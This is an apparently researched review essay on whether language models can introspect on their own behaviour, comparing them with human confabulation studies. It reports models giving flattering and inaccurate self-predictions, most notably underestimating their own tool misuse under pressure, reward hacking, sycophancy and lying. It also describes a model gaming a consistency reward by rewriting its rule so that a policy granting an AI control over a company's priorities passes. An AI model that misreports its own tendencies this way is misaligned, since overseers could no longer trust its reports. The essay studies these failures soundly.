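In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed participants pairs of photographs of women and asked them to choose the more attractive face. On some trials, the researchers secretly swapped the photographs, then asked participants why they had chosen the face they had actually rejected. Many did not notice the swap and gave reasons anyway, which the researchers called choice blindness.

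Hall and colleagues (2010) found the same effect with tastes and smells. Participants detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the switch was from cinnamon-apple to bitter grapefruit or from the smell of mango to that of Pernod. Petter Johansson told a British Psychological Society digest that interviews after the original experiment had confirmed that participants were not simply afraid to say something was wrong.

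In the original experiment, the explanations for switched and unswitched choices did not differ in emotional engagement, detail or confidence. *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson et al., 2006) then compared the words people used, with word counts and a statistical measure of similarity in meaning, and again found very few differences. If people normally remembered their reasons, we might expect them to sound less sure when explaining a face they had rejected. The similarity suggests that people often look at the face in front of them and find something to like about it, even when it is the one they chose.

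But a participant may use the same words, such as "I liked her smile," to report a remembered reason on one trial and an invented one on the next. Participants also have to remember which face they chose to notice a switch, so some failures to notice may come from poor memory for faces.

Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the photograph experiment, but for some choices an expert guided participants through a detailed description of how they had chosen. With this help, participants detected about 80% of the switches. The researchers concluded that people are usually unaware of their decision processes but can gain access to them. The detection rate shows at least that choice blindness depends on how people recall the choice, though not that the reasons they recalled had led to their choices.

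Nisbett and Wilson had allowed for such a result. They said their studies did not show that people could never report a process accurately, and that interrupting people during a process or coaching them might produce more accurate reports. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon (1980) replied that people can report reliably on thoughts they are attending to at the moment, and that errors arise when experimenters ask for reasons or for information that people never attended to. Someone who thinks aloud during Maier's puzzle could tell us which solutions he is considering but might still have no idea why the pendulum occurred to him.

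### Reported weights in people

In the older human research closest to the condo experiment, clinical psychologists and stockbrokers reported how heavily they weighted different pieces of information. A stockbroker, for example, judged a series of stocks and then stated how much he relied on each indicator, such as growth potential. Researchers compared his stated weights with weights from a regression on his judgments. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, reviewing these studies in 1971, found serious discrepancies between the two. Nisbett and Wilson were more struck that almost all of the studies had found at least some agreement, which they called a "lonely outcropping of accuracy".

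They attributed this to the formal rules that stockbrokers and clinicians learn for making such judgments and can recite. They proposed asking people to state their weights before seeing any cases, to say what weights a colleague would use, or to say what weights they had learned to use. A self-report would count as awareness only to the extent that it was more accurate than these answers.

A self-report can look accurate and still add little to what the person's answers about someone else predict. Suppose that brokers' reported weights correlate .60 with their actual weights, the weights they attribute to a colleague correlate .55 with those same actual weights, and the two sets of answers correlate .80 with each other. The self-reports alone account for 36% of the variation in the actual weights. The answers about the colleague alone account for 30%, and adding the self-reports raises this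 only to 37%.

More recently, Adam Morris and colleagues have found that people can report with some accuracy how much weight they give different factors when making choices. This counts against a blanket claim that people's accounts of their decisions are worthless. Nisbett (2006) still held a position close to that one when he called people "very unreliable informants" about why they act as they do. The finding also suggests that the accuracy of people's answers depends on the kind of question. A person may know that she cares more about price than size but not know that she chose the stockings because they were on the right.

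### What carries over to language models

Singh and colleagues explicitly compare models with people. As reasons for caution about models' apparent self-knowledge, they cite Nisbett and Wilson, and Asher Koriat's (1997) research on how people judge their own memory. People's judgments can rest on shallow cues such as familiarity instead of access to what they have stored.

Language models have the material for this kind of inference because human writing is full of it. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people get their causal theories from the explicit rules of their culture, its unstated assumptions, their own observations, and associations between the ideas of a cause and an effect, all of which appear in text. A model trained on thousands of accounts of why people buy condos can produce another about itself without using any information about how it chooses. If it works this way, it should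 be right about influences that people find plausible and wrong about those they find absurd. For example, it should tend to deny that the order of the options affected its choice, whether or not the order had an effect.

Common theories of motive cannot explain the condo reports, because the weights were random. The base models answered before learning the preferences, and they did badly. Nisbett and Wilson wanted a similar test for stockbrokers, who would answer before seeing any stocks. Of the explanations from the human studies, only the one about stockbrokers' formal rules remains possible for the condo reports, since the model may be reciting a stored description of the weights. A theory of motive is still a natural explanation for reports of native preferences.

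*Missing the Subject* argues that a model's self-reports rest on public text that could equally support a judgment about another system. On the paper's view, people who introspect cannot be mistaken about whose mental state they are reporting, but a judgment drawn from public text lacks that guarantee. Nisbett and Wilson's findings about outside observers raise a similar doubt about human self-reports, although they accepted that people have private knowledge of their sensations, emotions and plans. The paper's argument works well when the evidence is in the text, as with a model's estimate of its temperature, but it is harder to apply to Macbeth's random weights.

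Participants in the human studies had usually just made a judgment, often seconds earlier, and could remember the stockings or the novel, whereas a model in a fresh context has no such episode to remember. The condo questions are also about a disposition, while Maier asked what had caused one particular idea, so a model could answer the condo questions accurately without contradicting the human findings.

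Models are easier to study than people in one respect, because researchers can test whether a cue changed a particular answer. They can give a model the same question with and without the cue, in separate contexts and at temperature 0, and then compare the model's explanation with the cue's effect on that answer. Nisbett and Wilson could measure only the average effect on a group. They could not find out whether a particular student would have said "Tide" without having memorized "ocean–moon", because she could not take the test again as if for the first time.

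## General knowledge of how language models behave

The people in Nisbett and Wilson's studies seem to have explained their own behavior with a theory about people in general. A language model's explanations of its behavior may similarly rely on a theory about AI assistants. Its training data contains a lot of writing about them, including complaints that they flatter their users. Assistants also behave alike because companies train them on similar text for similar purposes. So a model's report that it would probably give in to an insistent user may well be correct, even if it is based only on general knowledge of assistants.

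General knowledge can also explain why self-reports transfer. A model might have learned a lot about how assistants behave without using that knowledge when someone asks about "you". Training on a few correct self-reports could teach it to use that knowledge in its answers. Its self-reports would then improve for every disposition that most assistants share, including those that training never covered.

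There is some direct evidence that models learn self-descriptions from text. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced one example, the denial of being conscious, through the training of two families of small models whose developers have published the training text. The denial was almost absent from the text used in the first stage of training, but common in the far smaller set of example conversations used later to teach models to act as assistants. After training on such conversations, a model spoke as an AI by default, but it largely stopped doing so without the formatting that marks speakers' turns.

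This suggests that what a model learns about assistants comes more from conversations that developers selected than from internet text about chatbots. But the models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and a stock denial is easier to copy than an estimate of how often assistants give in to users.

### Asking about "you" and about AI in general

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar tested whether models' descriptions of their behavior are about the model speaking or about AI assistants in general. They used twelve model entries from six companies. Six were small or mid-size models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested both with reasoning off and with a little reasoning.

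The nine evaluations measured exam knowledge, discrimination between applicants, sycophancy, choosing wrong answers that earn more points (reward hacking), lying under pressure, misusing tools under pressure, breaking an airline's booking rules, handing customers over to a human, and harmful acts such as blackmail in staged scenarios.

In the sycophancy evaluation, a model answers exam questions and the user then insists that a different option is correct. For each exam subject, the researchers measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer. They also asked the model to predict in how many of 100 such situations it would change its answer. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across subjects, so it measures whether the model can predict which subjects it gives in on most, not how often it gives in overall. A model that predicts the same rate for every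 subject scores zero.

The table gives the average scores across models and evaluations. A generic-subject question is the same question asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of "you".

| What predicts the model's behavior | Correlation with measured rates |
|---|---|
| **Given a description of the situation** | |
| The model's self-report | .04 |
| Its answer to the generic-subject question | .16 |
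| **Given the model's measured rates in other conditions** | |
| The model's self-prediction | .19 |
| An outside analyst's prediction | .28 |
| **Given the exact test items** | |
| The model's self-prediction | .24 |
| Its answer to the generic-subject question | .28 |
| Average of other models' predictions about themselves | .35 |
| **Given other models' measured behavior** | |
| Cross-model mean | .53 |

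Direct self-reports were almost useless. Showing the model the exact items helped, but it helped just as much when the question was about AI in general (difference −0.03, 95% interval −0.10 to +0.03). The cross-model mean, which averages the other models' measured rates without asking any model anything, did much better than either version of the question.

The outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, may have been better at reading records than some of the models it was compared with. To check, the researchers had six models each read the records of all six. The models predicted their own behavior from their own records (.24) no better than they predicted other models' behavior from those models' records (.25). The useful information was in the records, and the models had no special ability to interpret their own.

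The score of .35 for other models' predictions is limited evidence against self-knowledge, because the predictions were averaged, which removes some of their individual errors. In a rough calculation made for this report, if ten models' answers each correlate .25 with a target and .46 with one another, their average correlates about .35 with the target. Averaged predictions can therefore be more accurate than a model's own answer even if no single prediction is.

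### Whose behavior the answers fit

The link between a model's answers about itself and its answers about AI in general has two possible explanations. The model may use general knowledge of AI to answer questions about itself. Or it may answer questions about AI in general by working out what it would do, as you might estimate how many people would return a lost wallet by imagining that you had found one.

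The original wording made the second explanation quite plausible, because even the question about AI in general described the situation as happening to "you". Blandfort and Pawar therefore rewrote the descriptions in the third person for the six smaller models. With the exact items, the scores were .37 for questions about the model and .38 for questions about AI in general. The rewording removes one cue for the model to simulate itself, but a model that reads an exam question can still work out its own answer and use that to predict anyone's.

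A better way to separate introspection from general knowledge is to compare each model's self-predictions with every model's behavior. Self-predictions based on introspection should fit the model's own behavior best, while those based on general knowledge should fit all models about equally well. The self-predictions correlated .27 with the behavior of the model that gave them and .25 with the behavior of other models, a difference of only .02.

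However, a model's answers do seem to contain some information about the model itself. In an earlier round of tests, the researchers showed six models exam questions and asked each to predict how a named model would score. The predictions correlated with the actual scores at .41 when a model was asked about itself by name, and at .21 when it was asked about another model. But predictions about other models correlated better with the predicting model's own scores (.28) than with the named model's, so the higher correlation for self-predictions need not reflect self-knowledge. Reading a question apparently engages a model's own ability to answer it, which then affects its predictions about any model.

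That would be a kind of privileged information, and it is close to self-simulation. But the self-advantage on exam knowledge fell from +0.17 in these early tests to +0.03 on the data reserved for the final test.

The researchers also tested whether asking a model about "you" elicits information specific to that model. If a model gives in more often than other models on legal questions, and its self-predictions reflect this, it should predict a higher rate for itself than for AI in general on those questions. Across conditions, the researchers correlated the gap between a model's two predictions with the gap between its behavior and the cross-model mean. In four versions of the test, the correlations ranged from −0.03 to +0.05, and every interval included zero.

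### How much there is to know

A model can show knowledge of itself in particular only where it differs from other models. To estimate how much of each behavior was specific to a model, the researchers first had to separate real differences in behavior from measurement error.

The researchers measured each rate from a limited sample, such as 20 exam questions per subject, so the measured rate differs from the true one by chance. Even predictions that matched every true rate would not correlate perfectly with the measured rates. The correlation they would reach is called the noise ceiling, *c*. The researchers estimated it by simulating repeated measurements. If two sets of simulated measurements correlate .64 with each other, the ceiling is the square root of .64, or .8.

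A predictor's correlation with the measured rates is its correlation with the true rates multiplied by *c*. Let *r*_pool be the correlation between a model's measured rates and the cross-model mean. Then *r*_pool/*c* estimates how well the cross-model mean tracks the model's true rates, and the square of that is the share of the true variation it accounts for. The rest is the knowable self-specific share:

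1 − (*r*_pool/*c*)².

If *r*_pool is .6 and *c* is .8, their ratio is .75, and its square is about .56. Knowledge of how other models behave could then account for about 56% of the variation, which leaves a self-specific share of about 44%.

On exam knowledge, the share was only about .04, because models do poorly on the same subjects. Predicting a model's scores from the cross-model mean could give a correlation of about .98 with its true scores (the square root of .96), so perfect self-knowledge could add only .02. So if a model predicts its exam results no better than an outsider does, we learn almost nothing about whether it has self-knowledge. The same is largely true of reward hacking, where the share was about .10.

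The share was highest, at about .97, for breaking the airline's rules. But this evaluation had only seven test conditions, and by our rough calculation a correlation of zero across seven points has a 95% interval of about −.75 to +.75. Results from several models narrow this interval, though perhaps not by much, because all the models were tested under the same seven conditions. The models were also given only the opening of a potentially long conversation with a customer. A model with accurate information about its own tendencies might still fail to predict how the conversation would develop.

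The discrimination evaluation is probably the most useful of the nine. A model makes decisions such as whether to approve a loan, and the researchers measure how the applicant's age, sex and race affect the outcome. The evaluation had 33 test conditions, models received all the relevant material, and about three quarters of the reliable variation was specific to each model. Self-predictions and predictions about AI in general both scored .26. This tie is good evidence for the general-knowledge account because self-knowledge could have improved the self-predictions considerably, but the evidence is limited because only seven of the twelve entries behaved consistently enough to be scored.

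The self-specific share is an upper limit on what a model could report, because a model may differ from others in a stable way that it cannot detect. The estimate also depends on which other models are compared, so adding a model from an unusual company could change it.

### The flattering shift

On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behavior, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general (interval 11 to 19 points). The difference was 9 points when models were shown the exact items. On exam knowledge, where a high score reflects well on the model, they predicted higher scores for themselves than for AI agents in general, so they were not simply giving lower numbers whenever the question was about them.

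Their answers suggest this is because models often respond to questions about what they would do by stating a policy, such as that they would not do such a thing, and predicting exactly zero. When asked about AI in general, they more often estimate a frequency. In 27% of the paired answers about individual items, the model gave zero for itself and a higher figure for AI in general, while in 3% it did the reverse.

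More explicit questions can make this worse. One Gemini model predicted, on average, that it would reward hack 75% of the time. After the researchers explained that this meant picking a wrong answer to earn points, its prediction fell to zero.

Models' more flattering answers about themselves are sometimes more accurate than their answers about AI in general. On reward hacking, their direct self-reports were too low by only 2 percentage points on average, while their answers about AI in general were too high by 31. But self-reports were too low on average in all nine evaluations, and by 42 points for misuse of tools under pressure. A model's assurance that it would not misuse a tool is therefore weak evidence that it won't. Blandfort and Pawar recommend asking about AI in general when nobody can measure the behavior directly. They added the analysis of the shift after seeing the test results,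 so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons they had planned.

### What the cross-model mean leaves out

The results contain some evidence of self-specific information. After the researchers controlled for the cross-model mean, self-predictions made from the exact items still had a partial correlation of +0.12 with behavior (interval +0.05 to +0.20). Most of this came from the discrimination and sycophancy evaluations. Direct self-reports added nothing detectable.

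A partial correlation of this size could come from limited self-knowledge or from general knowledge. The cross-model mean describes how one group of models behaved, and a model's prediction might reflect a feature of an item that matters for assistants in general but had little effect on that group. Comparing the partial correlations for self-predictions and generic-subject answers could help distinguish the two explanations. If both correlations were equally high, general knowledge would be the simpler explanation.

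The intervals also include small effects. For the comparison between the two kinds of question, the interval includes an advantage of about .03 for self-predictions, roughly an eighth of their total score. The claim that larger models' self-reports are no more accurate is less secure. On the four evaluations suited to that comparison, direct self-reports from the frontier models scored .02 higher than those from smaller models, with an interval from −.12 to +.17. Across the twelve entries, exam performance and self-report accuracy correlated at .48, which was not statistically significant but is hardly evidence that there is no trend.

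Before scoring the final test data, the researchers wrote down 13 predictions. Nine held, one held partly and three failed. The failures included the predicted self-advantage on exam knowledge and tool misuse, and the prediction that the data would rule out more than a very small benefit from scale. The researchers correctly predicted the main finding, that removing the self from the question does not reduce accuracy.

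Some models rated themselves as resistant to sycophancy in the subjects where they were most sycophantic. In the early tests, a procedure that learned when to reverse a model's answers raised one method's score from .23 to .35. The answers contained information about the model, but taking them literally would have misled a reader.

### Training models on their own behavior

Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models to report their own measured behavior. The main target was a gap in how models answer yes/no questions. A question about a behavior can be worded so that either "yes" or "no" affirms it, and the gap is how much more often a model affirms the behavior when the affirming answer is "yes". Overall rates of agreement are similar across models, but these gaps barely correlate between models, so general knowledge of how models behave is little help in predicting them.

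In training, the researchers showed the model sample questions of one kind and asked how many of 100 similar questions it would answer with "yes". They then tested it on 40 categories of question that were not in the training.

| Model | Correlation with own gaps before training | Correlation with own gaps after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | .46 | .93 |
| Gemma-4-31B | .76 | .95 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | .76 | .85 |
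| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −.17 | .72 |

These are large gains on native dispositions that differ between models, and they are the study's best evidence for self-knowledge. Self-simulation could explain them, because a model can silently answer the sample questions and count its "yes" answers. The new categories may also have resembled the old ones so closely that another model trained on the same records could predict the gaps just as well. Blandfort and Pawar do not report that comparison.

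The training also changed the behavior the models were learning to describe. Qwen's reports after training correlated .95 with its old behavior and .85 with its new behavior, so it was partly describing how it used to behave. The researchers call this a fixed-point problem. Training again on the new behavior might change it again, and the reports would be fully up to date only if the behavior eventually stopped changing. The researchers say that Llama, whose behavior changed most, also partly described its old behavior. However, the correlations they report for Llama are higher for its new behavior (.93) than for its old behavior (.74).

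The skill transferred poorly to the original evaluations. Gemma's direct self-reports about discrimination improved by .41, but the cross-model mean also became .12 more accurate because training had made Gemma's behavior more typical. A generic description fits a more typical model better, even if the model has learned nothing about itself. Subtracting the .12 leaves a gain of .29 that may be specific to Gemma. The corresponding gains for the other three models ranged from .07 to .14. The gains did not carry over consistently to sycophancy or exam knowledge.

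The researchers also trained models as Binder and colleagues had, to predict some property of their next answer. Llama's accuracy on new categories rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the average score of its direct self-reports about broader tendencies rose only from .18 to .19. The other three models showed a similar pattern.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest an explanation for the difference. When a model reads a prompt, the forward pass computes information about the answer it is about to give, and training only has to teach the model to report that information. However, no single forward pass needs to represent a rate across many situations, such as giving in to users on 30% of history questions. Training can teach the model to state the rate for one kind of question, but this gives it a remembered fact that won't help with other kinds.

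They present this as a hypothesis and propose several tests. One is to show a model all the items at once and ask for an overall rate. If the difficulty lies in combining many answers, the model should do worse on this than when it predicts each item separately and the researchers average the predictions. Another is to look for the rate directly in the model's internal activity.

The condo experiment counts against a simple version of this hypothesis. Macbeth's weights also summarize many choices, yet GPT-4o reported them fairly well before any training on reports, either by using a stored description or by simulating choices. So a model may be able to report a general tendency that no single forward pass represents, if it can retrieve or reconstruct that tendency.

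### Can a self-description identify its author?

If models describe AI assistants in general, it should be hard to tell from a self-description which model wrote it. Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026), in *The Quine Test*, examined a related question: can one model reproduce another's choices by following its self-description? (A quine is a computer program that prints its own code.)

Ten models made 110 choices between pairs of short options, such as a rounded or an exact figure for a headline. Each model also described its values, its preferences and how it makes decisions. The researchers gave this description to other models as their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and had them answer the same questions.

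The similarity scale runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that two models choose each option with identical probability. A model compared with a fresh run of itself scored .979, while two different models typically scored about .89. This scale makes models look more alike than they are. Three of the models scored between .83 and .89 with one another, yet in a pilot no two of them had the same majority choice on more than three quarters of the questions. The models therefore differed enough for a good self-description to convey something specific about the model it described.

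The self-descriptions did not make other models choose more like their authors. With descriptions of about 500 words, average similarity to the author fell slightly, from .892 to .875. The researchers also checked which of two possible authors a model had moved further toward after reading a description, and it was the true author in 46 of 96 cases, when guessing would give 48. In a more sensitive comparison, a model ended up only .006 closer to an author after reading that author's description than after reading another author's.

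Models can follow another model's self-description if it specifies choices clearly enough, which is evidence against the explanation that they cannot turn a description of values into choices. Babu and colleagues gave some models explicit policies, such as always being cautious and deferring to experts, and had them describe themselves while following those policies. These descriptions raised other models' similarity to the describing model by .185, almost as much as the policies themselves did (.198). This test was easier, though, because the describing models had the policy in front of them as they wrote, and the policies moved their choices much further from other models' choices.

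The failure of the ordinary self-descriptions doesn't show that they were untrue or generic. We would expect generic descriptions to fail, but dozens of true examples also failed to help models imitate the author. When the researchers gave models between 50 and 57 examples of the author's real choices and tested them on different questions, average similarity changed by −.008, with an interval from −.041 to +.024. Only a list of the author's answers to the test questions produced a large gain, of .097. The experiment is better evidence that such descriptions are a poor substitute for measuring preferences than that models lack self-knowledge.

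### Random weights and shared dispositions

General knowledge poorly explains the reports about Macbeth's condos, because Plunkett and colleagues drew his weights at random. For such weights, Blandfort and Pawar's *r*_pool should be close to zero and their self-specific share close to one.

This protection doesn't apply to native preferences such as Jean Valjean's taste in cereal, because different models probably agree on them. If they do, a description of what AI models in general would buy for Valjean would also describe GPT-4o fairly well.

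General knowledge alone does not explain why report training raised the correlation for native preferences to .71, because GPT-4o presumably had that knowledge already. In *Strangers to Themselves*, changing the question from "you" to AI in general raised the score from .04 to .16 without giving the model any new information. A model can evidently have relevant knowledge and fail to use it when asked about itself. Report training may have led GPT-4o to use more of what it already knew about typical preferences.

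Researchers could test this explanation by having several other models choose cereals for Valjean and averaging the weights estimated from their choices. General knowledge of what models prefer could be enough to produce self-reports that correlate .71 with GPT-4o's weights if this average correlated .8 with those weights, but would be unlikely to if it correlated .4. Researchers could also ask GPT-4o, before and after the report training, what weights a typical AI model would use for Valjean. If those answers improved as much as its self-reports did, the training probably improved its use of general knowledge.

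A native disposition that varies between models would be a stricter test than either Macbeth or Valjean, because fine-tuning did not create it and general knowledge of how language models behave cannot predict it. The yes/no gaps in Blandfort and Pawar's training experiment fit that description, and models learned to predict them in new categories. To rule out self-simulation as well, the prompt would have to name the category without showing any questions the model could silently answer.

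## Learned reporting habits and the shuffled-label control

Training may improve a model's self-reports without giving the model any new access to itself. The model may have learned which answers are usually right, or how to use the answer format and scale, both of which are reporting templates. Its behavior may also have changed so that it now matches what the model says.

### Learning the usual answers

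Zeng and colleagues trained models on many kinds of questions about their own behavior and measured how much the models outperformed a fixed answer. Their benchmark has nine tasks. In one, the model predicts whether an edit to a prompt would change its answer. In four, it estimates a number, such as the probability that it will get a problem right. In two multiple-choice tasks, it chooses which of three edits would be most likely to change its answer, or which of three parts of the prompt affects its answer most. In the other two, it predicts its whole output or rewrites a prompt so that its answer changes.

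Models sometimes answer questions about their own behavior by considering what is usual. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated that its code for one problem would call at least one function from a list of built-ins 92% of the time, reasoning that max(), which was on the list, was the most common choice. Only one of its five sampled solutions called a listed function.

The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. An answer earned up to one point for matching the model's measured behavior and half a point for following the required format. The training questions came from about 100 public datasets, and the test questions from four others.

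The skill score is the raw score minus the base-rate baseline, which is the score a model would get by always giving the best fixed answer. A raw score of .95 therefore means a skill of zero if edits change a model's answer 5% of the time, but a skill of .45 if they change it half the time. For the two free-text tasks, the researchers set the baseline at zero.

The table shows skill before and after training on a mixture of tasks. The averages for the two task groups are new calculations from the paper's results for each task.

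| Model | All nine tasks | Seven tasks with a fixed-answer baseline | Two free-text tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −.007 → .092 | −.104 → .000 | .333 → .414 |
| Qwen3-8B | .108 → .120 | −.013 → −.002 | .531 → .545 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | .080 → .127 | −.027 → −.001 | .456 → .572 |

All three models improved, but on the seven tasks with a fixed-answer baseline, their average skill after training was almost exactly zero. On average, they did no better than they would have by always giving the most common or average answer to each kind of question. Llama's improvement on these tasks is therefore what we would expect if it had mostly learned the usual answers.

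The positive averages come from the free-text tasks, where general competence raises the score because the baseline is zero. For example, one trained model had to change a question about a society's first annual exhibition so that its own answer would change. It replaced "first" with "second", which would change almost anyone's answer.

A model whose skill averages zero can still have skill on particular tasks. After training, all three models had positive skill at choosing the most influential edit (.112 for Llama, .111 for Qwen and .074 for GPT-OSS). The baseline is also hard to beat, because it uses the distribution of correct answers in the test, which the model has to guess. Suppose two edits change a model's answer 10% and 30% of the time, and the model predicts 30% and 50%. It has ranked the edits correctly and got the difference between them right. But the researchers score numerical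 answers by squared error, so its predictions score .96, while answering 20% for both edits would score .99.

Training on one task often improved others. Llama trained only to identify the most influential part of a prompt improved from −.058 to .148 at choosing the most influential edit. Training on that task itself raised it only to .068. This looks more like a transferable skill than a memorized answer, though Llama could have learned to recognize the sort of instruction that usually influences models. Training Llama to predict how often a feature appears in its output also raised its skill at recalling its confidence, but only from −.261 to −.099, which is still worse than a fixed answer.

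After fine-tuning models on questions about how likely an edit was to change an answer, Zeng and colleagues also asked them to predict each other's behavior. If the models had learned to consult their own decision processes, each should have predicted itself better than the other models did. Qwen and GPT-OSS fit this pattern. Qwen predicted its own behavior with a skill of .129, compared with .067 for GPT-OSS, and GPT-OSS predicted its own with a skill of .125, compared with .085 for Qwen. But Qwen could outperform Llama even at predicting Llama, though this comparison is hard to interpret because Llama was much worse at such questions before training. Zeng and colleagues conclude that success depended at least as much on general ability as on whose behavior was being predicted. They therefore describe the gains as closer agreement between reports and behavior and don't claim that the models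 introspect.

### Learning the format and the scale

Zeng and colleagues gave an unreadable answer the worst possible score. Before training, GPT-OSS often reasoned until it ran out of space and never answered. This happened in the first recorded attempt of seven of its 12 training runs, but in none of the last recorded attempts. Learning to finish an answer raises the score without any new self-knowledge.

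To see how much this mattered, the researchers treated the raw score as *pq*, where *p* is the share of answers that are readable and *q* is the average quality of those answers. They then divided the improvement into two parts:

gain from quality = (*p*₀ + *p*₁)/2 × (*q*₁ − *q*₀)

gain from format = (*q*₀ + *q*₁)/2 × (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

For example, suppose that *p* rises from .60 to .90 and *q* from .70 to .76. The score rises by .264, of which .219 comes from format and .045 from quality. In the actual experiment, quality accounted for 38% of the improvement in GPT-OSS, 45% in Llama and 88% in Qwen. These quality shares may include gains from learning the usual answers, because the calculation doesn't subtract the fixed-answer baseline.

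Format may also explain a surprising case of transfer. The researchers trained models only to predict the rating, from 1 to 10, that a judge would give their behavior in a long conversation after an earlier message was changed. This training improved the average skill of Llama and GPT-OSS on the nine quite different tasks but reduced Qwen's. Format mattered most for the two models that improved.

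Fine-tuning on correct answers can even teach a template so rigid that it makes the model's other reports worse. When Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama only to estimate how likely an edit was to change its answer, its average skill across the nine tasks fell from −.007 to −.069, and it produced gibberish on some questions that required other kinds of answers. Reinforcement learning on the same question raised its average skill to .070. Plunkett and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on correct answers, but their test questions had the same format as their training questions, so a rigid template would have done no harm.

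A model can also improve by reporting what it already knows with less noise. The following calculation is new and does not come from the papers. It uses Plunkett and colleagues' results for GPT-4o, whose reported weights correlated .54 with its learned weights before report training and .74 after it. Noise weakens a correlation as follows:

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in the reports that isn't noise. If it was .50 before the training, the true correlation was .54/√.50, or about .76. If it then rose to .94, the observed correlation would rise to .76 × √.94, or about .74. The model would know no more about the shoppers than before. (Errors in the learned weights lower both observed correlations by the same proportion, so they don't affect the argument.)

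It is doubtful that there was that much noise, because each report was already an average of ten. If single reports about the same shopper correlate at *ρ*, the reliability of their average is 10*ρ*/(1 + 9*ρ*), which is .50 only if *ρ* is about .09. Plunkett and colleagues used temperature 0, so almost all the disagreement would have to come from the different pairs of condos in the prompts. A model that was retrieving a fact about Macbeth would be unlikely to give such inconsistent reports. A model that simulated one choice per report might, since its reports should correlate at about .13. But to reach a reliability of .94, the reports would then have to correlate at about .61, which simulating one choice at a time couldn't produce.

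But averaging doesn't remove errors that repeat, and correcting those errors may be the more plausible way for a template to help. Suppose GPT-4o sometimes takes "how heavily" to mean "how importantly" and reports a weight of −80 as 80. If it does this for every attribute of about 30% of the shoppers, a correlation of .74 falls to about .54. Fifty correct reports, with about half the numbers negative, could well be enough to correct the misunderstanding.

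Researchers can check both possibilities without training another model. To estimate the noise, they can average five of the ten reports on each shopper, average the other five, and correlate the two sets of averages. To find misunderstandings about signs, they can check whether the untrained reports have roughly the right size but the wrong sign more often than expected by chance.

### Changing the behavior instead of the report

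*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) trains models to make their descriptions of themselves consistent with their behavior. The model describes its behavior in one context and acts in another, and a scoring procedure rates how well the description fits the action. The training can change the descriptions, the behavior or both.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained only the descriptions. Llama-3.1-8B had already learned to produce flips of 100 imaginary coins, each with its own probability of heads. For 50 coins, it had also seen the correct probability. For another 40, the researchers rewarded it for stating probabilities that fit its own flips. The remaining 10 had no report training.

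On those ten coins, R² rose from .24 to .64. R² is 1 when the stated probabilities match the flips perfectly and 0 when they are no better than giving the average for every coin. A comparison model that had seen correct probabilities for all 90 other coins reached .62. The researchers also discouraged changes in the flips, so a shift in behavior probably doesn't explain the gain.

Unlike a correlation, this R² penalizes errors of scale. By a new calculation, a model that would otherwise score .64 would score .24 if it stated every probability about .16 too high, so correcting such an error could account for the whole gain. This explanation is less likely because Llama had already seen correct answers for 50 coins, but a correlation for the ten coins would help settle the question.

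The second experiment shows how training can change behavior. The researchers asked Llama how it handled kinds of sensitive requests, such as those involving personal data, and it described its rule for each in two or three sentences. Eight judges, each with different ethical instructions, decided whether its responses followed the rule. Explanation training used their decisions to change the rules, and behavior training used them to change the responses.

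To test whether the rules were informative, the researchers asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to predict whether Llama would refuse each of 400 borderline requests, with and without seeing the rule. They measured the benefit of the rule as a share of the greatest possible improvement:

normalized gain = (accuracy with rule − accuracy without rule) / (1 − accuracy without rule)

The last column of the table is a new calculation from the other two.

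| Model | Accuracy without the rule | Normalized gain from the rule | Implied accuracy with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.0% | −.09 | about 71% |
| After explanation training | 73.2% | .81 | about 95% |
| After behavior training | 78.5% | −.29 | about 72% |

Behavior training made Llama's responses easier to predict for someone who had not read the rule, and reading the rule made the predictions worse. Pres and colleagues suggest that Llama's original rules were vague, so training it to follow them pushed it toward the behavior of a generic, well-aligned assistant. Blandfort and Pawar's training also made one of their models more typical.

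The researchers also had Gemini write requests that Llama should refuse according to its own rule. Llama refused 36% of them before training and 62% after behavior training. A control model refused slightly more than that, although the judge that rewarded its responses had no access to any rule. Training that doesn't use a model's self-reports can therefore bring its behavior closer to them.

Explanation training has its own shortcut, which is to give a rule that is easy to follow. In one example, Llama wrote a policy that gave an AI assistant final control over a company's product priorities. None of the eight judges thought the policy followed Llama's rule for requests about AI identity and control. After explanation training, its rule for these requests prohibited instructions for hacking credit card systems, suicide and physical harm. Llama still wrote the policy, and all eight judges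 agreed that it had followed its rule.

The new rule may be true, but it contains little information about AI identity or control, since Llama gave a similar list of extreme harms for requests from children. Researchers could test how much the rules depend on their subjects by giving Gemini the rule for a different kind of request. If its predictions were just as accurate, the rules would mostly describe a general willingness to comply.

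A model rewarded only for consistency between its self-reports and its behavior can succeed in even simpler ways. It would be perfectly consistent if it refused every request and said so, so Pres and colleagues added a reward for engaging with requests. Their models also tended to converge on saying that they follow the principle "be safe" in every situation.

### Shuffling the labels

In the shuffled-label control, researchers repeat the report training with the correct answers reassigned at random, then test the model on the same held-out dispositions. What the control shows depends on how they reassign the answers.

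| What researchers shuffle | Example | What the model can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Weights within a report | Macbeth's weight for ceiling height becomes his weight for square footage | The format, the scale and which numbers are common |
| Whole reports across contexts | Thor gets Macbeth's five weights | The format, the scale, and patterns common to all reports, such as a large first number |
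| Answers across models | The model learns the weights that another model uses for Macbeth | The format, the scale, and anything that wording cues or general knowledge can predict |

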